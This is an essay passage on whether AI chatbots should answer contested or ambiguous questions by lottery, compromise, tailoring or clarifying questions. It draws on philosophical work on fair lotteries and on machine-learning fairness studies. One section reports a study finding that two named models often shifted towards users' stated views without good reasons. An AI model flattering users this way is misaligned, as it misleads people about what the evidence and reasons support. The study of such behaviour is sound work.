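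Not everyone agrees that a chance is worth anything to the loser. David Wasserman, for example, objects that nobody can eat chances. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, distinguishes three purposes that a lottery can serve: keeping favouritism out of a decision, showing people that the decision-maker takes their claims equally seriously, and distributing chances, which people want. The third is the controversial one.

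### When the claims are uncertain

Jain and colleagues extend Broome's argument to jobs, benefits and medical treatment that organisations allocate with machine learning. They add that organisations usually have to predict how strong each person's claim is, and often do so poorly. In a standard dataset for predicting income, 95 per cent of people have a recorded description that fits both high earners and low earners. An organisation that always picks the highest scores acts as if its predictions were certain, and the people whom the model underrates lose out every time.

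The harm grows when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants, all of whom have equal claims. If the employers share one ranking, 75 per cent of applicants get no interviews. If each employer runs its own lottery, that share falls to 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent, although the number of interviews is the same.

Randomising need not reduce accuracy much. Jain and colleagues tested it on Swiss records, aiming to give job-search help to the quarter of unemployed people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered the success rate, the share of places that went to such people, by only 0.8 per cent. A more selective method did better. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data, gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked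 in the top quarter, and held a lottery for the remaining places, weighted by how many versions had ranked each person that high. With one type of model, this randomised 32 per cent of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent.

Another argument for randomising appeals to the public interest rather than to what any individual is owed. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ideally ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others dislike, and critics complain that it rewards blandness. If one model answers a large part of the public's questions, distinctive answers could all but disappear. Sampling from a mixture keeps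 them in circulation and stops any one view from always prevailing.

### A good answer is not scarce

Philosophers who defend lotteries generally accept two conditions that Spiekermann sets out. The good must be too scarce to meet every claim, and dividing it must be impossible or very harmful. A kidney meets both conditions, but an answer to a private question is not scarce.

Broome's theory then counts against the lottery, because a chance of having a claim met is only a substitute for meeting it, and is no use to someone whose claim could be met in full. For example, a pharmacist might have plenty of two medicines and two customers who need different ones. Tossing a coin for each customer would give both an even chance of the right medicine, but the pharmacist could meet both claims in full by asking what each customer needs.

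Scarcity returns when one text must serve everybody, such as a ruling that two siblings have agreed to share or a statement that a committee will publish. Broome's argument then applies fully if no compromise is good enough. The survey participants were also more open to drawing lots for scarce goods, which fits this argument.

A lottery can also make sense when the model can't tell which group a user belongs to. Suppose 80 per cent of users belong to group 1, which wants the verdict a = (1, 0), and 20 per cent to group 2, which wants the balanced answer b = (0, 1). A model that always gives a earns an average reward of 0.8, but group 2 never gets what it wants. An even lottery gives each group an expected reward of 0.5. The worry that the same people bear every mistake applies here as much as in hiring.

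However, this lottery lowers the average reward from 0.8 to 0.5, whereas the one in the Swiss data involved almost no loss because it was among people whose predicted claims were nearly equal. A developer who can't distinguish the groups and knows that one is much larger has to sacrifice a lot of user satisfaction to give the smaller group an even chance.

The public-interest argument still applies even though answers are not scarce, but it supports variety more than chance. If one company's model always gave verdicts and another's always gave balanced accounts, both kinds of answer would stay in circulation. Users could also learn which product suited them and return to it, which a lottery prevents.

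### What a developer can tell the loser

Contractualists, in ethics, judge a policy by the strongest complaint any one person could make against it, without adding complaints together. They disagree about whether complaints should depend on people's prospects or on what happens to them. Spiekermann discusses a case from Johann Frick, who thinks they should depend on prospects. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another leaves 999 in 1,000 unharmed and kills the rest through random complications.

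Frick defends the second vaccine because it gives every child the better prospect. Contractualists who judge by outcomes reply that about 1,000 children will almost certainly die, and that this is no better than sacrificing 1,000 children whose names are known.

The siblings example divides them in a similar way. Before the draw, nobody has a complaint against the even lottery over a and b, since the compromise c = (0.4, 0.4) gives each group less in expectation. After the draw, a loser has 0 and could have had 0.4 under the compromise. This is the strongest complaint if complaints are measured by how badly off the person ends up. If they are measured by the size of the loss, a user who gets the compromise but would have won the lottery has a stronger one, because that user loses 0.6. A contractualist who looks only at results therefore does not have to reject the lottery.

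Spiekermann thinks both sides overlook what the decision-maker can truthfully tell the loser afterwards. The best reason to give is "you could easily have won", which has to be true of the loser as the person they are now, so fair odds alone are not enough. An ordinary coin toss passes this test because a slightly different flick of the thumb would have reversed the result.

Other lotteries with the same odds fail this test. Suppose an official settles a dispute between two 50-year-olds by looking up the random numbers that once decided which university each attended. The loser could have had the winning number only by studying in another city and leading a different life. In a variant of the vaccine case, 1,000 children carry genes that make the vaccine fatal, and nobody knows which children they are. Every parent faces the same odds, but those 1,000 children had no chance of surviving the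 vaccine.

The test distinguishes between ways of varying a chatbot's answers, even if half the population gets each answer in both of the following cases. If the chatbot picks an answer at random for each request, a user who got the verdict could easily have got the balanced account by asking a moment later. If the answer depends on the user's language or dialect, the user would have needed a different upbringing to get the balanced account.

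The answers don't need to be random in the physicist's sense. Frick argues that nobody has a reason to prefer a quantum lottery ticket to a scratch card with the same odds. Spiekermann replies that the loser of the scratch card could easily have picked another card, while the children with fatal genes had no such alternative. Ordinary software-generated random numbers should be acceptable for the same reason, as long as the software does not fix each user's number in advance.

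Even so, "you could easily have won" explains to the loser why someone else got the good. A user with a private question can complain instead that the model could have given both users what they wanted. Spiekermann's reason does not address that complaint, because the theory assumes that people cannot share the good.

### Like users, unlike answers

A lottery may give different answers to two members of group 2 who send the same prompt. Critics objected to the same kind of unequal treatment in an earlier use of randomness in machine learning. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) discusses classifiers that equalise the error rates of two groups by deciding at random for some members of the group they would otherwise serve better. These classifiers waste information the decision-maker already has, treat members of that group differently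 through luck alone even when the evidence about them is equally clear, and make that group worse off without helping the other.

That last objection fails for the siblings lottery because tossing a coin, instead of always giving the verdict, raises group 2's expected reward from 0 to 0.5. The objection about waste holds only if the model has some evidence of what the user wants.

The objection about unlike treatment is harder to dismiss. A defender can say that the two members of group 2 were treated equally because they had equal chances. This is a good answer when equal results are impossible, as when there is only one kidney to give. But if both users could get the balanced account, equal chances look like a poor substitute.

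### Draws that users cannot see

Keeping a lottery secret undermines two of the three purposes that Spiekermann lists, because a hidden lottery neither shows users respect nor reassures those who suspect favouritism. It can still serve the third purpose, distributing chances, but philosophers dispute that purpose most.

Keeping the randomisation secret also misleads users, whereas people who enter a raffle know that the draw is random. Someone who reads a confident verdict on a quarrel will probably take it for the model's considered judgement rather than one of two equally likely answers.

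A developer can remedy this by telling users about the draw, for example with a note that the model gives another kind of answer to this question half the time. The developer can also link to the other answer beside the note. Every user can then read both answers, and the draw determines only which one comes first. Telling users about the draw therefore makes it more defensible but also, for private questions, almost unnecessary.

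### Variety that no single user meets

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) object to measuring a model's pluralism across all its outputs. Researchers commonly ask whether a set of answers to one prompt covers the reasonable views, or matches how common each view is in the population. But each user sees only one answer from that set, in a conversation where they may already have revealed their own opinion.

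Vishwarupe and colleagues are mainly concerned with flattery. A model that agrees with everyone produces the full range of opinions across the population, while each user hears only their own. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100, using prompts about contested values. Both models often shifted towards the user's view without giving good reasons. The test is small, and they acknowledge the difficulty that its scores depend on a judgement about which reasons are good.

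Answering at random does not flatter users, but it leaves the same gap between the answers given across the population and what each user sees. A user who happens to get the verdict can't tell from it that other people would see the quarrel differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues want the disagreement to be visible in the conversation itself. They ask models to state the limits of any view they express, to point out when it conflicts with other reasonable views, and to change position in response to reasons, not pressure.

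A lottery is meant to divide satisfaction fairly between groups, and it can do this even if no user learns that the groups disagree, which partly answers the objection. Frequent users will also see both kinds of answer over time, and anyone can ask the model to answer again. But someone who asks about a serious moral question only once gets one side of it, and a stranger getting the other side doesn't help them.

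### Taste, values and facts

How much uneven luck matters depends on the kind of question. If one group likes short stories with sad endings and another likes happy ones, a reader who gets the wrong ending loses little and can see at once what is wrong. Readers don't need to be told that others prefer a different ending. Uneven luck is tolerable here, although the model could also easily ask which ending the reader wants.

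Choosing an answer at random can mislead users on questions of contested values, such as whether a grown child owes money to a parent. An even lottery is impartial over thousands of conversations, but each user may see only one side. If someone wants help thinking the question through, an explanation of the disagreement helps them more than a one-sided answer does, even one they agree with. A lottery is more reasonable if users have asked for a verdict and know that the model could defend either one.

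Factual questions are different again, because wanting a false answer gives nobody a claim to one. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 70 per cent likely and answer B 30 per cent likely. A model that always asserts A is right with probability 0.7. One that asserts each answer as often as it is likely to be true is right with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The lottery prevents everyone from making the same mistake, which has some value when a shared error would be disastrous. Telling every user that A is probably right, and giving the probability, achieves more than either policy because it passes on all the evidence and lets cautious users protect themselves.

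Jain and colleagues limit their proposal in a similar way. They reject randomising in criminal justice because a court must establish whether the accusation against each defendant is true, and one defendant's claim to a correct verdict does not compete with another's. The same reasoning applies to someone who asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. For questions like this, ensuring that every answer meets a minimum quality matters far more than each user's chance of getting a good one.

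### Asking first

If the model can't tell what a user wants, it can ask. In the siblings example, tailoring the answer gives each user a welfare of 1. If answering a question lowers the user's welfare by k, the user ends up with 1 − k, which is better than the lottery when k is less than 0.5 and better than the compromise when k is less than 0.6. The user gets this amount for certain, so asking is better by both the ex ante and the ex post standard. If the question reveals the right group only 80 per cent of the time, asking is better than the lottery in expectation only when k is below 0.3.

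Noriega-Campero and colleagues made the same proposal for classifiers. Instead of randomising, their method collects information about each person until a prediction is confident enough, so people who are harder to classify answer more questions. They compared it with randomised classifiers on data about poverty in Mexican households and adult incomes in the United States. With the same total amount of information, their method made substantially fewer errors for both groups in each dataset.

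Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study how many questions a language model should ask. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences about an answer, such as whether an email should open with a greeting. Users belong to one of two clusters. Those in one cluster start with a 0 for every preference and those in the other with a 1, and each preference then flips with probability p. The model asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's utility is

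U = n − k − B.

A question therefore costs as much as one wrong guess.

When the clusters are the same size and the model asks nothing, it gets half the preferences right on average. After one question it can guess that the user's other preferences match the answer. Each guess is right if both preferences followed the cluster or both flipped, so the expected utility is

(n − 1) · [(1 − p)² + p²].

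With ten preferences and p = 0.1, this is 7.4, compared with 5 for not asking. One question is worth asking as long as p is below one third. Above that, users in the same cluster have too little in common for the answer to reveal much.

Unequal clusters show why average utility is a poor guide to fairness. Suppose 90 per cent of users belong to one cluster and no preference ever flips. If the model doesn't ask a question, it guesses that everyone is in the majority, so majority users get 10, minority users get 0, and the average is 9. If it asks one question, everybody gets 9, so the average is the same. With even a little noise, not asking gives the higher average, and a developer who maximises average utility will then spare the majority one question by leaving the minority with almost nothing.

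### Averse to inequality, but not random

Park and colleagues next apply a welfare function that can penalise inequality. It raises each user's realised utility to the power 1 − γ and averages the results, with a scaling factor that ensures welfare rises with utility. Like α in the earlier family, increasing γ from 0 moves the function from the average utility towards the minimum. As with any welfare function of realised rewards, some fixed response is always best, so the model never needs to randomise.

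The best fixed response does change with γ. At γ = 0, the model caters entirely to the user's likely cluster. With more aversion to inequality, it hedges by including some features that suit each cluster. In the maximin limit, it identifies the least likely kind of user, given the answers so far, and guesses the opposite of that user's preferences. Any fixed response will get every guess wrong for some kind of user, and this one makes such users as rare as possible.

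Their model also favours hedging for a reason unrelated to the ex post standard. It assumes that each feature adds the same amount to utility, whatever the other features are. A coin toss between ten 0s and ten 1s gives each cluster five correct features on average, and a response with five 0s and five 1s also gives each cluster five. A blend is therefore always worth as much as the lottery it replaces, so the assumption rules out the cases in which lotteries help most, where a compromise is worth less than the lottery, as in the siblings example.

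As aversion to inequality grows, the best number of questions first rises, because some extra questions help the model find minority users, and then falls. A user whose remaining preferences are all the opposite of the guesses gets n − k − (n − k) = 0, however many questions the model asks. So when only the worst-off user counts, asking can't help, and with ten preferences and p = 0.1 the best number drops back to zero.

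Park and colleagues tested the theory on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They coded each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and they reduced the penalty for each question to 0.3. The best number of questions was four at γ = 0, nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility but favoured people with common tastes, while asking all ten gave everyone the same result. The best number did not fall again, because the penalty for a question was now smaller than the penalty for a wrong guess.

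The experiment supports the claim that concern about inequality changes how much a model should ask, but it probably overstates the case for asking everything. Asking all ten questions leaves each person with 10 − 3 = 7. Guessing that a person likes none of the ten kinds is always wrong about exactly two, so it would give everybody 8 without any questions. The experiment did not test this option because it used the most likely preferences as guesses at every level of γ, although under the theory an inequality-averse model should choose its guesses differently.

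### Tailoring from context

A model can often guess what a user wants from the wording of the prompt or from earlier conversations. If it guesses right more than half the time for both groups, tailoring gives both a higher expected reward than the even lottery. But these cues are often more reliable for one group than for the other.

Suppose the cues point to group 1 for 90 per cent of group 1's members and also for 60 per cent of group 2's. A model that follows the cues gives group 1 an expected reward of 0.9 and group 2 only 0.4, which is less than the lottery would. Ex ante maximin recommends a mixture of the two methods. When the cues point to group 2, the model always gives the balanced answer. When they point to group 1, it gives the verdict two thirds of the time and the balanced answer otherwise. The expected rewards are then

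group 1: 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6
group 2: 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6.

This resembles the partial lotteries of Jain and colleagues, which randomise only where the evidence leaves real doubt. It also protects the members of group 2 whose cues are misleading, because without the draw they would get the wrong answer every time.

Tailoring has a danger that is not included in the numbers. A model that infers a user's moral or political views and answers to match produces the agreement that Vishwarupe and colleagues criticise. Tailoring the form of an answer, such as its length or difficulty, is safer than tailoring its position on a contested question.

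### What developers' guidelines favour

OpenAI's current guidelines lean towards asking users what they want and tailoring answers to them. In October 2026 the company revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The new version, presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should shape the model's understanding of what people want.

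In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new Spec with the old and reports that a model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and ask for clarification when it needs to. It should use what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, and it should not privately decide what someone "really" wants. OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). It concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

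These provisions justify giving different answers to people who want different things, but not to people whose wishes and circumstances are the same, as a lottery would. Another of the five values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model does, so a model that draws its verdicts at random should not let a user believe that everyone gets the same verdict.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. An emphasis on character does not alone settle how consistent a model should be across users. A fair-minded adviser gives different people different advice, but can usually say which facts about them led to the difference.

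### Giving several answers at once

A model can also give a complete verdict followed by a complete balanced account, and let the user choose. Unlike the compromise c, this response contains what each group wants, but it takes longer to read. If the extra reading lowers each user's welfare by 0.2, each user gets 0.8.

The table compares the methods for the siblings example, using illustrative costs. It assumes that users answer correctly when asked, and that cues are right 80 per cent of the time for both groups.

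| Method | Expected reward for each user | Lowest reward for any user | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery over a and b | 0.5 | 0 | Nothing |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | A tolerable middle answer |
| Asking, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | A user who can state a preference |
| Tailoring from cues | 0.8 | 0 | Informative cues |
| Both answers in full | 0.8 | 0.8 | A user who can ignore one of them |

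The lottery's advantage is that it is the only method with no requirements in the last column, which matters when the other methods' requirements can't be met. Some users can't say what they want until they have seen it. Two complete answers are tiresome when a voice assistant reads them aloud, and useless when the model has to act instead of advise, for example by booking one restaurant for a party that is split between two.

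Showing several views on a contested question has a benefit beyond the reward, because it lets each user see the disagreement. But always presenting two sides can suggest that they are equally well supported, so the method suits disagreements about values better than disagreements about facts.

### Where a lottery is easiest and hardest to defend

The restaurant booking is close to the ideal case for a lottery. The party must share one result, no third restaurant would please both halves, and the choice is a matter of taste. If the members know that the software will choose at random, and it does so only after they have stated their preferences, those who lose can accept that they had an equal chance of winning. The case is stronger if both restaurants are good enough that nobody will have a miserable evening.

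Private questions can approach this ideal when the model has no evidence about the user and no practical way to ask. A developer who randomises in such cases should make a fresh draw for each request, so that the same people do not lose every time, and should make the other answer easy to get. The lottery becomes harder to justify as the groups become less equal in size, because giving the smaller group an even chance then leaves more users without the answer they want.

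The other extreme is a patient, alone at night, who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until morning. One answer is better than the other, a bad draw could be fatal, and the patient cannot know that the answer was chosen at random. A patient who got the worse answer would not be comforted to learn that other people with the same pain got better advice. The chatbot could ask one more question about the symptoms, which would take a few seconds.
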